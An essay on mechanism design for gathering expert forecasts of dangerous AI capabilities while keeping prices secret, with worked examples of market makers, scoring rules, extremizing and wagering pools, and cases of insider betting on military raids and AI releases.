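# Collecting expert forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities while keeping the prices secret

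## How a forecast can reveal hazardous information

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Those who think the event likely buy, those who think it unlikely sell, and the trading price serves as a forecast. The magazine Asterisk (2026) traces the idea to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices combine scattered local knowledge better than a central planner can. Two public exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, now handle billions of dollars of bets a month, mostly on sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections. Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have tried smaller markets for their own staff.

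Anyone can read the price on a public prediction market, and that is usually its appeal. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting insider trading, describes prediction markets as mechanisms for turning dispersed private information into a public signal. A public signal is less desirable when the question is whether an AI system will soon help someone build a weapon or break into a network, because both the agency preparing for the attack and the person planning it want the best available estimate. The problem is therefore to collect experts' judgments and combine them into a single forecast, the aggregate, while keeping it from most of the people who want to see it. The sponsor is the body that asks the question, pays for the answers and has the right to read the aggregate.

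### From a contract to a probability

A contract might pay $1 if some event happens by the end of next year and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 30% expects it to pay 30 cents on average. She buys if the price is 20 cents, which pushes the price up, and sells if it is 40 cents, which pushes it down. Trading stops when nobody sees a profit in moving the price further, which is why people read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) states this argument for a risk-neutral trader, one who cares only about her average gain.

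A market price can't be read as a reliable probability when traders can't profit enough from correcting it. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a price that is off by 4% on a question that closes in a year. A trader who can earn 5% in the stock market over the same year will leave the error alone. Fees and doubts about whether the exchange will settle honestly also discourage corrections. The problem is worst in small markets. A Kalshi contract on German COVID-19 cases traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and the event then happened. Asterisk found only about $25 million of trading in markets on AI, and judged them too poor to guide decisions.

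A market for experts on dangerous AI would have few traders and distant end dates, so somebody would have to pay people to take part. The usual vehicle for the subsidy is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out the standard design. For a yes-or-no event the program keeps track of one number, q, the net quantity of "yes" contracts it has sold, and applies a cost function:

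C(q) = b ln(1 + e^(q/b))

A trader who buys *a* more contracts pays C(q + a) − C(q). The price per contract for a very small purchase is the slope of C at q, e^(q/b) / (1 + e^(q/b)), which is always between $0 and $1 and equals 50 cents when q is zero.

Suppose b is $100 and the market opens at 50 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 80% buys until the price reaches 80 cents, which takes about 139 contracts and costs her $91.63. If the event happens, she collects $138.63, a profit of $47; if it doesn't, she loses the $91.63. Given her beliefs, she expects to gain about $19, and she would expect less if she stopped at any other price. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) adds that honest trading is the best strategy provided the trader considers only the current trade. A trader who plans to trade again later may have reason to mislead.

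The constant b sets how much money it takes to shift the price. With b at $1,000, the same 139 contracts would move it only from 50 cents to about 53. The constant also limits the sponsor's loss. According to *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on a related market maker, the loss equals b times the logarithm of the ratio of the closing price to the opening price for the outcome that occurred. From a start at 50%, the loss can never exceed b ln 2, or $69 in the example, where b is $100. A sponsor who opens at 5%, as one might for a rare disaster, could lose as much as $300 if the disaster happens. The expected loss is far smaller, at most about $20 by Hanson's formula, if the sponsor really believed the probability was 5%.

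If the closing prices are used as the probabilities of the outcomes, the sponsor's expected loss is proportional to a standard measure of how far the forecast moved between opening and closing. The sponsor is in effect paying for information in proportion to the amount it receives. When the price is open, so that anyone can see the aggregate forecast as it changes, everyone else gets the same information free.

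### Polls and scoring rules

In a prediction poll, participants state probabilities instead of trading. A formula, in the simplest case an average, combines their answers, and the organiser scores each participant's forecast once the outcome is known. The forecasting website Metaculus works this way.

Participants need a reason to state what they really think. A proper scoring rule provides one, because it is a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known example uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 20%. If she reports 20%, her score will be 0.64 with probability 0.2 and 0.04 with probability 0.8, which averages 0.16. If she reports 50%,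 her score will be 0.25 whatever happens. In general, someone who believes p and reports r expects a score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so misreporting raises her expected score by the square of the gap between her report and her belief.

Markets and polls can both reward forecasts using a scoring rule. Hanson built his market maker from such a rule. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one and collect the new forecast's score, provided they pay the previous forecaster's score. A trader in such a market has to know the current forecast to decide whether to change it, but a poll participant does not. A poll's organiser can therefore use sealed elicitation, which is any procedure in which people submit forecasts without seeing one another's or the aggregate, and still apply the same scoring rule.

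### Why a true forecast can do harm

A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to cause large-scale harm directly or to substantially help someone attempting it. Several developers now say their own tests cannot rule out a high risk of biological or cyber misuse, so there are obvious buyers for forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do next.

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities may be hazardous themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced terms for such hazards in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by their effects (an "enemy hazard", for instance, makes an adversary stronger) and partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal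 pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be enough for someone able to work out the details, and sometimes it is enough to show that a thing is possible.

A forecast best fits Bostrom's category of attention hazard, in which pointing people towards an especially potent idea causes harm, even if the idea is already in print. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search through countless ways of doing harm, so anything that narrows the search helps. A forecast poses little data hazard, because a probability contains no blueprint.

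A forecast can save an attacker time even if it teaches him no techniques. Suppose he knows that exactly one of twenty methods works, but not which. If he tries them in random order, he needs 10.5 attempts on average. Suppose he then reads expert forecasts that give one method a 60% chance of working and divide the remaining 40% evenly among the other nineteen. If those percentages are right and he tries the most likely method first, he needs 5 attempts on average.

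It is much less certain how far this applies to real attackers. A forecast helps an adversary only if it differs from what he already believes, and experts who rely on public sources may have little to tell him. Bostrom says he does not assess how common or serious the harms he catalogues are. He also gives reasons against automatic secrecy: ignorance has its own dangers, restrictions on information have often served special interests, and an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is worth having. A sponsor who hides a forecast clumsily can therefore create the attention hazard it was trying to avoid.

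### Where the information gets out

A question's wording reveals information before anyone makes a forecast. It has to be precise enough for a judge to settle the question later, so anyone who reads it learns which task, type of system and date the sponsor has in mind. Hiding the price doesn't protect this information, because every forecaster has to read the question.

The level of the aggregate forecast can also help an attacker. Seeing 40% for one capability and 2% for a similar one gives them the kind of ranking that shortened the search described above. Changes in the forecast can be more hazardous than its level. If a forecast stays at 10% for months and then doubles in a day, an observer can guess that somebody has learned something and start looking for what happened just before. Some exchanges also record trades on a public ledger, where observers can see which accounts bought. *ForesightFlow*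 cites six new Polymarket accounts that bought in the hours before the strike on Iran in February 2026.

Forecasters may be able to work out one person's forecast from a change in the group average. If nine forecasters average 20% and the average rises to 26% when a tenth joins, the tenth answered 80%. If the others know that she works with an unreleased model, they can also infer something about what that model can do.

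Resolution, the official decision on whether the event happened, reveals information more directly than a forecast does. A public "yes" on a dangerous capability shows that it is achievable. If the sponsor withholds each "yes" but publishes every "no", readers will soon work out what a missing answer means.

Keeping the resolution secret doesn't help much either if the payouts reveal it. A forecaster who reported 20% and receives a Brier score of 0.64 knows that the event happened. The sponsor's accounts can also reveal the closing price. With b at $100 and an opening price of 50%, a loss of $47 on a "yes" means that the market closed at 80%. Even the receipt for a small trade reveals a price, since a bill of $5.12 for ten contracts means that the price was 50 cents when the trader arrived. Peter (2005), in *Terrorism Futures*, a blog post answering a proposal by Hanson to hide some prices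 in markets on terrorist attacks, noted that the exchange would have to delay telling traders about their own trades and how much cash they had left for other bets. Peter expected this to deter many traders, though he was unsure whether the lost trades would have added anything useful.

Finally, the sponsor can reveal a forecast through its visible response, such as stockpiling a drug or ordering an urgent inspection of one type of equipment. Bostrom makes the general point that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. A sponsor could avoid this leak by never acting on its forecasts, but then the money it spent on them would be wasted.

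### Hiding the person and hiding the result

"Private" prediction markets, as the term is often used, hide individual bets but publish the forecast, so they would help only with the subtraction problem. Cummings and colleagues start from the example of an employee who knows that a product will be late but doesn't want to bet against her own team, for fear of insulting colleagues or angering management. They want to give her plausible deniability, so that nobody can infer her bets from what the market shows. The company can still read the forecast, which is why it set up the market. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) describes one such mechanism, which conceals the true state of the market and publishes a version with random noise added. An attacker who sees the noisy price could still learn that a method has a 60% chance of working, give or take two points, which is precise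 enough to be useful.

Conversely, a ministry could run a poll that records each expert's name and keep the result secret from the public. The ministry would still know how each expert answered. For an employee of an AI company whose honest answer would embarrass her employer, that may matter more than whether the result stays secret. A sponsor that wants candid answers about dangerous capabilities may therefore have to hide the result from the public and the experts' names from itself, and a technique that does one will not automatically do the other.

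### Who sees the aggregate, and when

For the result itself, the options come down to four.

| Arrangement | Does the public see the aggregate? | Do participants see it while forecasting? |
|---|---|---|
| Open price | Yes, as it changes | Yes |
| Members-only price | No | Yes |
| Sponsor-only price | No | No |
| Delayed price | Only after a set time | Depends on the design |

Company prediction markets like those at Google and Microsoft are open only to members. Members can learn from the price and correct it, but the sponsor has to rely on every one of them to keep it secret. This is unreliable with hundreds of members, and even less reliable if members can use what they have seen to trade elsewhere.

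When only the sponsor can see the price and its movements, others can still see the question's wording, the payouts and what the sponsor does later, but participants can no longer learn from one another. This may or may not make the forecast worse. Bostrom describes a line of drivers at a junction with no usable sign, each with a private hunch that is right two times in three. If the first two both turn the wrong way, which has a one-in-nine chance of happening, the third discounts his own hunch and follows them, as does everyone behind him. If thick fog kept each driver from seeing the car in front, about two-thirds would take the right road.

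Publishing prices after a delay keeps the public benefit of open prices and gives the sponsor a head start. Until the delay ends, either members or only the sponsor can see the prices, so the design has the weaknesses of whichever option the designer picks. A delay suits hazards that expire, since a forecast about an attack next week is harmless in a month. But Peter expected many of the contracts to cover a broad span of time, and could not see how a rule about attacks in the coming week would apply to those. A delay is less suited to forecasts of AI capabilities, because a system keeps its abilities after the embargo ends. For these forecasts, the delay helps only to the extent that defenders manage to use the extra time.

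## Cases in which public prices gave secrets away

Since 2023, people with inside knowledge of military raids, air strikes and AI announcements have bet on them in public prediction markets, or are accused of doing so. The cases show that some people will trade on a secret even after promising in writing to keep it. It is less clear whether anyone watching the price could have learned the secret in time to use it.

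### Bets on military operations

The best-known defendant is Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army Special Forces. Prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he opened a Polymarket account around 26 December, placed about 13 bets totalling $33,034 on Maduro's removal and US military action in Venezuela, and made $409,881 in profit. Three days after the raid he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email address.

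Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to charges that include wire fraud and using confidential government information for personal gain. Jury selection took place on 7 December 2026, and opening statements were expected the next day (Fisher, 2026, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*). The defence says the information was already public (Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*). The judge also left for trial the question of whether the contracts were swaps, a type of financial contract that federal commodities law covers (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

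Ynet's *An Air Force major knew about the date of the attack* describes an indictment that an Israeli court released in February 2026. According to the indictment, an air force reservist attended a classified briefing in June 2025 on the coming attack on Iran, signed a confidentiality agreement, and sent the date to a friend on WhatsApp. The friend told five other people, won more than $150,000 on Polymarket and split the money with the reservist. The pair allegedly made about $5,000 the same way that September, before a strike in Yemen. Prosecutors charged both men with bribery, obstruction of justice and passing on classified information, and the friend with aggravated espionage as well. Both had been in custody since late January, according to JNS's *Polymarket leads to whole new category of insider trading*.

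Israeli prosecutors charged another air force officer in May 2026, and the authorities had arrested a third by August, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*. The officer charged in May said in his defence that the whole air force gambled. Also in August, US authorities were preparing charges against a second American serviceman, who had allegedly made more than $1 million, according to a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting in NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026).

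In the biggest of these cases, the price itself gave very little away. If Maduro had looked himself up on Polymarket, he would have seen a price of about 7 cents, though Lazarus, in *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets*, suggests he might have seen what the soldier knew. The odds had been around 5% to 7% for weeks, according to the national security site The Cipher Brief. The price was also low before the strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that one of the six new accounts that profited from the strike placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. Anyone who looked only at the prices would have thought both operations unlikely. The public record of trades was a better clue, because it showed new accounts staking large sums on a single event.

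Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, scores this kind of leak by dividing the price movement before the news by the whole movement from opening to settlement. A contract on US forces entering Iran by the end of April 2026 scored 0.113, meaning that about 11% of the movement came before the news. This result is hard to generalise from, since only one of the eighteen Iran contracts Nechepurenko tried had the data needed for a score.

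Polymarket's prices may have stayed low partly because its markets are large. Traders put about $89 million through eleven contracts on Venezuela and Maduro, so $33,000 was a small part of the total. A purchase of that size would move the price much more in a subsidised market for a few dozen AI experts. If the sponsor used Hanson's market maker with b set at $10,000 and opened the market at 7%, it could lose at most about $27,000, and a single purchase of $33,034 would push the price from 7% to about 97%. Anyone who could see the price would easily notice an insider's purchase of that size.

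### Bets on AI releases

Some staff at AI companies appear to have bet on their employers' plans. Before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser in 2025, 13 accounts with no trading history, all opened within 40 hours of the announcement, bet $309,486 on the launch date. These figures come from the data firm Unusual Whales, as reported by Wired and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The firm flagged 60 accounts in all whose bets on OpenAI products suggested inside knowledge. In December 2025, a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information.

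OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 after an internal investigation found that the person had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. The company had recently banned such bets explicitly. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that few of the more than 100 companies, banks and law firms its reporters asked had done the same. Federal prosecutors in New York have since indicted a Google engineer for trading on corporate information on Polymarket, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*.

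The accounts that bet on OpenAI are anonymous, so their link to its staff is inferred from timing. The owners of the four winning accounts could also have heard a rumour or guessed well. The dismissal is firmer evidence, because OpenAI knew whom it was investigating. The dismissal matters to a sponsor because people who work with unreleased models are the forecasters it would most like to recruit. The leaked information, though, was a set of launch dates, which OpenAI was about to publish anyway.

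### The statement on AI risk

The best-documented leak happened on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ten days before the statement came out, a Manifold user opened markets on whether a well-recognised statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Several people who knew about the statement began to buy. They later explained their trades to Manifold, which published the story as *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*.

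The May market opened at 50%, and traders with no inside knowledge soon pushed it down to 10%. Early on, bets of about $3 in play money were enough to make the price jump. As outsiders grew suspicious, the insiders tried to hide their buying. A few agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep getting cheap contracts, and others filled the comments with jokes to make the buying look like a prank.

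One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure, correctly, that somebody had inside information. He noticed that a well-known buyer would pay up to 90% for the June and July contracts but much less for May, and inferred that the date was uncertain. The day before publication he put the chance for May at only 55%, and he lost play money betting against it.

The Center for AI Safety asked the market's creator to delete it, and he asked Manifold whether it would. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect information. It suggested quieter steps, such as hiding comments, but warned that these might attract attention too. The creator hid some comments and changed his username, which had been his real name. Other traders found this odd and shared the link. After the statement came out, Manifold apologised to the center but said it would probably keep refusing such requests,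 partly because an unprecedented deletion would itself draw attention. A reader of the article argued that a site should never remove a market for a reason connected with its subject, because careful observers will learn something from the removal. A sponsor that opened a public market and later wanted to remove it would face the same problem.

The statement came out on 30 May and made headlines. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, complained of an unnecessary risk, because an early leak could have come before the organisation had a press release ready. He did not describe any actual damage. The Israeli military also said that the bets on its operations had caused no operational harm, according to Calcalist's *Israelis indicted over Polymarket betting using classified military intel*. US forces found Maduro at home, which suggests that the bets had not warned him. The absence of known harm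 is only mildly reassuring, because an adversary who had learned something useful from the prices would have good reason to keep quiet.

### What an observer can infer from a jump

Most of these cases came to light because the bets won. Journalists don't write about an account that stakes $30,000 on an invasion that never happens. The cases therefore don't show how often a sudden price jump comes from somebody with inside knowledge, which an adversary needs to know before the event.

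Suppose an insider is trading in 10% of markets, and the price jumps in 30% of markets with an insider and 5% of those without. Out of 1,000 markets, 100 have an insider, and 30 of those show a jump. Rumours, mistakes and ordinary news produce jumps in 45 of the other 900. An observer who sees a jump should therefore put the chance of an insider at 30 out of 75, or 40%.

A market without a jump is less informative. Of the 925 such markets, 70 have an insider, so the observer's estimate falls only from 10% to about 8%. The result also depends heavily on how common insiders are. If they trade in 1% of markets, only about 6% of markets with a jump have an insider, compared with 86% if they trade in half of all markets. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) makes this point about real detection systems and recommends treating the kinds of market where insiders are plausible separately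 from the rest.

An adversary can also make price jumps a less reliable sign of insider trading by placing false bets. A lawyer quoted by The Cipher Brief imagines an enemy who bets heavily on a power grid failing so that American agencies will guard the wrong target. If false bets raised the rate of price jumps in markets without insiders from 5% to 15%, only 18% of jumps would occur in markets with insiders.

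The percentages in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Mitts and Ofir made the best-known attempt to find informed trading on a large scale, though they covered only Polymarket. They examined more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026 and scored each account's betting in each market on five features: size compared with other people's bets, size compared with the same trader's other bets, profit, timing, and how one-sided the betting was. They flagged 210,718 combinations of account and market. Of these, 69.9% won, far more than chance would produce, for a total profit of about $143 million. They call the profit figure a lower bound because they left out small positions and could not catch traders who kept their bets modest to avoid detection.

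The win rate is less impressive than it looks because Mitts and Ofir used profit to help select the bets. The statistician Harry Crane objected in Business Insider's *'Informed' traders on Polymarket netted $143 million in 'anomalous' profit since 2024* (2026) that a winning bet counts for much more than an identical losing one. Most of the 20 most suspicious bets concerned the 2024 US election, whose result no insider could have known because too many people decided it. An account whose winnings closely matched those in an Israeli criminal case ranked no higher than 3,662nd. Mitts calls the method "just a statistical screen". He and Ofir write of "informed" trading, which includes trading by people who did good research, rather than "insider" trading.

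Another group of researchers, whose work Nechepurenko reviews, flagged 1,950 Polymarket accounts that opened within a week of an event, bet only on that event, made at least $1,000 and then stopped. Nechepurenko lists innocent explanations, such as newcomers drawn in by a big news story or regular traders who open a new account for each bet to protect their privacy. Nobody has checked how many of the 1,950 were really insiders. The method also excludes accounts that lost money, so it can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate the example needs.

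Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) offers stronger evidence because it covers all settled Polymarket markets and counts losing bets too. It examines bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35% or less. If the prices were right, no more than 35% of such bets should win in the long run. Overall, 14% won, and in political markets 25% won, but in military markets 52% did. The group warns that surprises can produce the same pattern without any insiders, as Trump's victory did in 2024. Bets on the same event also win or lose together, so a few unexpected wars could explain much of the excess. The group also reports that some automated trading programs look for signs of insider activity and alert their users to copy the bets. A foreign intelligence service could look for the same signs.

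The most useful evidence for a sponsor comes from *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), a study of 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. It compared markets about one person or company with markets about broad quantities such as inflation or a share index. When trading became very one-sided, its direction helped predict the outcome in the first kind of market but not in the second. The paper's example is a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity members bet on what they had heard, and the price fell from about 70 cents to 30. Bezos did not attend. A question about what one developer's next model can do is much more like the Bezos market than like a market on inflation, because a small group of people may already know the answer.

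### Whether prices on AI capabilities should be public

None of these cases involved a price on a dangerous AI capability, so both sides of the argument have to extrapolate.

The argument for secrecy is that an attacker has limited time and money, and a public forecast could help him use them better. It could shorten his search, as in the example of the twenty methods. It could also help him decide whether to work with the AI systems he has or wait for better ones, and have everything else ready when the new capability arrives. He might infer from a sudden jump in the price that somebody at a developer has just watched a new model succeed. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, has praised his site for creating a financial incentive to "divulge information to the market". That incentive is dangerous on this subject because the better the market works, the more information it gives attackers.

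Punishing insiders doesn't solve this, because the information is out before anyone catches them. Prosecutors announced the charges against Van Dyke more than three months after the raid. Lazarus therefore wants regulators to vet contracts before trading starts. Congress took a similar view in 2003, when it stopped a Pentagon market on Middle Eastern events days before its launch. According to Fisher, the US commodities regulator approved a rule against contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war on 4 December 2026. A public market on AI-assisted attacks might well fall under that rule.

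The argument for making prices public is that an attacker can do little with a probability. A date alone would have been enough for Maduro to escape, because he could have slept somewhere else. But someone who learns that experts see a 40% chance of a capability next year still has no method, materials or model. Developers also publish information about their own safety tests, which is often more specific than a price.

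Many more people could use the same forecast for defence, including hospitals, software companies, local governments and legislators, and no sponsor could put them all on a confidential mailing list. If the price is public, outsiders who think the forecast is wrong can bet against it, and voters can ask officials why they have done nothing about a risk that has doubled. If only one agency knows the forecast, it can ignore it without anyone finding out. A low public price can also calm a scare or, as Manifold's article suggests, show that nobody is working on something that needs doing.

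Whether a public forecast helps attackers more than defenders probably depends on how narrow the question is. An attacker learns little from a forecast of whether any AI system will substantially help an attacker within five years, but a legislature could use it to plan a budget. A running comparison of several specific methods would be far more useful to the attacker, and few defenders outside specialised agencies could do much with it.

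Much of the benefit of openness also doesn't require a live market. Observers can infer a secret from a price jump only if they can see the price move, and Van Dyke's bets drew attention because anyone could look up the trades. A sponsor could publish one combined forecast a year without revealing price moves or trades. The public would still get a warning, though it could come up to a year late, and outsiders couldn't correct the forecast in the meantime.

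## Ways to collect forecasts without showing a price

Even a sponsor that publishes only one figure a year needs a good forecast from people who can't see a market price. It could run a sealed poll, a wagering pool, a single auction, or a market whose price only the sponsor can see. The choice affects who puts up the money and how much participants can work out about the group's forecast once they have been paid.

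### A sealed poll

In a sealed poll, each expert privately sends the sponsor a probability, and the sponsor pays her under a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. Suppose the payment is $1,000 multiplied by one minus the Brier score. An expert who believes the chance is 5% and reports 5% expects to receive $952.50. If she reports 10%, she expects only $2.50 less, so nearly all the money pays her for taking part rather than for precision. Thirty such experts would cost the sponsor about $28,600 per question.

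A poll has no price, trades or receipts. Each expert's payment depends only on her own answer and the outcome, so it doesn't reveal what anyone else answered. The payment does reveal the outcome to her, which is a problem when the outcome has to stay secret. She can also tell others her own answer, and the sponsor's staff can see every answer and who gave it.

Cummings and colleagues note that paying each forecaster separately makes it easy to protect privacy but gives people a reason to create fake accounts, since someone who answers under ten names collects ten payments. A sponsor that recruits known experts can prevent this by checking their identities.

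Giving one prize to the most accurate expert might save the sponsor money, but it can encourage experts to misreport their beliefs. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a blog post by forecasters, warns that trying to finish near the top differs from trying to be accurate, especially when there are few questions. Suppose thirty experts all believe the chance is 5%, and the prize depends on one question. An expert who reports 5% ties with everyone else, but if she alone reports 0%, she wins outright 95% of the time. If they all reason this way, all thirty will report 0%, and the sponsor won't learn that they believe the chance is 5%.

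The sealed poll is the most familiar of the four designs, because an ordinary expert survey is a sealed poll without the scoring.

### Why the sponsor can't just take an average

Suppose five experts all start from an estimate of 5%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 5% is 1 to 19. Doubling gives 2 to 19, or 9.5%. All five experts report 9.5%, so the average is 9.5%. But if the pieces of evidence are independent, together they double the odds five times. That gives 32 to 19, or about 63%.

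In an open market, the first expert would push the price from 5% to 9.5%. The second would see that price, add her own evidence and push it to 17%. The remaining three would take it to 30%, 46% and 63%. In a sealed poll, the experts can't build on each other's answers, so the sponsor has to combine their evidence afterwards.

The usual method is extremizing, which means moving the averaged forecast further from the starting estimate because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. The calculation uses the logarithm of the odds, since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. If L₀ is the starting log-odds and L̄ is the average of the experts' log-odds, the combined forecast is

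L = L₀ + k(L̄ − L₀)

When k is 1, this is a plain average. When k equals the number of experts, it treats every expert's evidence as completely separate and gives 63% in the example. A k of 2.5 would give 23%.

The formula gives the wrong answer when the experts share evidence. If all five had read the same unpublished test result, the odds should double only once, to give 9.5%, but a sponsor that set k at 5 would still get 63%. Specialists in AI read many of the same papers and use many of the same systems, so much of their evidence probably overlaps. A high k is better suited to five people who work at different companies and have each seen a different unreleased model.

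Extremizing also magnifies mistakes. If each piece of evidence justified raising the odds by only half, but the experts doubled them, the correct pooled forecast would be 29%. A single outlier can also distort the result. If four experts report 9.5% and the fifth reports 50%, the average is about 18%, but the formula with k at 5 gives 94%. One expert could therefore cause a false alarm, either through overconfidence or deliberately.

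A common version of the formula ignores the experts' starting estimate and moves every average away from 50%. With k at 2.5, it would turn the five reports of 9.5% into 0.4%. This is worse than not extremizing, because the experts had found reasons to raise their estimates.

A sponsor could reduce these errors by asking each expert for a starting estimate and a list of the evidence that changed it. It could also choose the k that would have worked best on past questions, but few questions about dangerous capabilities have been settled.

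The forecast is easier to protect when the experts have different evidence. If one of the five experts leaks her answer, an outsider learns 9.5% but not the sponsor's combined forecast of 63%. If they all relied on the same evidence, her answer would reveal the forecast.

### A wagering pool

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, designed a scheme for groups with no sponsor to pay them. Each participant reports a probability and puts a wager into a common pot. Once the outcome is known, the operator divides the pot according to accuracy. With the Brier score, the formula for a yes-or-no event is

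profit = wager × (average Brier score of the pool − own Brier score)

The average counts each person's score in proportion to the wager. Suppose three people take part:

| | Wager | Report | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100 | 10% | −$40.50 | $19.50 |
| Ben | $100 | 30% | −$8.50 | $11.50 |
| Chloe | $200 | 60% | $49.00 | −$31.00 |

If the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.81 for Ana, 0.49 for Ben and 0.16 for Chloe. Chloe's score counts double because she wagered twice as much, so the average is 0.405. Her profit is $200 × (0.405 − 0.16), or $49, and Ana and Ben lose $49 between them, since the profits always add up to zero.

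Participants expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, and they gain nothing by splitting a wager among fake accounts. Lambert and colleagues proved that only this family of formulas has both properties while also paying out exactly what was wagered, treating everyone alike and never letting one person's better report raise another's expected profit. No one can lose more than they wagered or make a profit larger than their wager.

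Forecasters don't need to see each other's reports before choosing their own, so the operator can keep the reports sealed, but the payments still reveal a lot about them. If the event happens, Ana can work out from her loss that the pool's average score was 0.405. If she also knows that the pot held $400, she can remove her own score from the average and find that the other two averaged 0.27, the score of someone who reported about 48%. Their actual average report, weighted by wager, was 50%. If Ana and Ben compare losses, they can work out that Chloe won $49, and if they also know her wager, they can calculate that she reported exactly 60%.

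Cummings and colleagues show that any scheme in which profits always add up to zero has this problem, since all the participants but one can together work out what the last one won or lost. They solve it by adding random noise to the payments, so that profits add up to zero only on average.

The pool can also reward people who know nothing about the subject. Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that when the other participants disagree with each other, anyone whose report falls within a certain range is guaranteed a profit. If Ben knew what Ana and Chloe had reported, he could report 43.3%, the weighted average of their answers, and make $4.17 whatever happened. Any report between about 39% and 49% would guarantee him some profit. Sealing the reports makes this harder, though a rough guess at the others' views might be enough.

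The stakes are also very small for rare events. Suppose two experts wager $1,000 each, one reporting 2% and the other 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the second expert pays the first $1.05. Lambert and colleagues suggest a variant in which the reports of half the participants set the scale for scoring the other half, so that scores vary most in the range where people disagree. But this variant no longer protects against fake accounts.

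The biggest problem for a sponsor is that a pool pays no profit to people who agree with each other. The five experts who all reported 9.5% would only get their wagers back, although together they had enough evidence for a forecast of 63%. A sponsor could add its own money, but then a poll would work just as well.

The 2008 paper is theoretical and leaves tests with real people to future work. It assumes that participants don't change their minds because others disagree. A follow-up, *Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, found that the pool still performs well when they do. The nearest working system may be Flew, which the research firm Four Pillars describes in a report funded by Arcium, an encrypted-computing company. Flew has reached a test network. It encrypts "yes" or "no" bets and reveals the sizes of the two pools only at settlement. Bettors pick a side instead of stating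 a probability, so Flew is closer to betting on a horse race than to Lambert's design.

### A sealed call auction

In a call auction, traders don't buy and sell one after another. Each privately submits a schedule of how many contracts she would buy or sell at each price. At a set time the operator adds up the schedules, finds the price at which supply best matches demand, and carries out every trade at that price. Suppose the totals for a contract that pays $1 are these:

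| Price | Contracts that traders would buy | Contracts that traders would sell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 900 | 0 |
| 20 cents | 600 | 250 |
| 30 cents | 400 | 400 |
| 40 cents | 150 | 700 |

If buyers want 400 contracts at 30 cents and sellers offer 400, the market clears at that price and the sponsor reads it as a forecast of 30%. In practice, the two quantities seldom match exactly. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, an article on a Danish auction for rights to grow sugar beet, gives an example in which the best price was 199 kroner, with buyers wanting 2,349 tons and sellers offering about 2,057.

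A schedule lets a trader take account of other people's evidence without seeing it. She may think a contract is worth 9.5 cents on her own evidence, but realise that the price could reach 20 cents only if others had found similar evidence. She can therefore offer to buy at 20 cents too, which a poll doesn't let her express. This reasoning is hard for an expert who has never traded, though, and she might get it wrong. Lambert and colleagues note that the best order in auctions like these depends on what a trader expects others to do, whereas in their pool she does best by reporting her honest forecast, whatever others do.

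The traders pay one another, so the sponsor doesn't have to contribute money. But if all the participants hold the same view, there may be no trades. The sponsor can fix this by making a standing offer of its own. For example, if it offers to sell 1,000 contracts at 5 cents each, and each pays out at most $1, it can lose at most $950.

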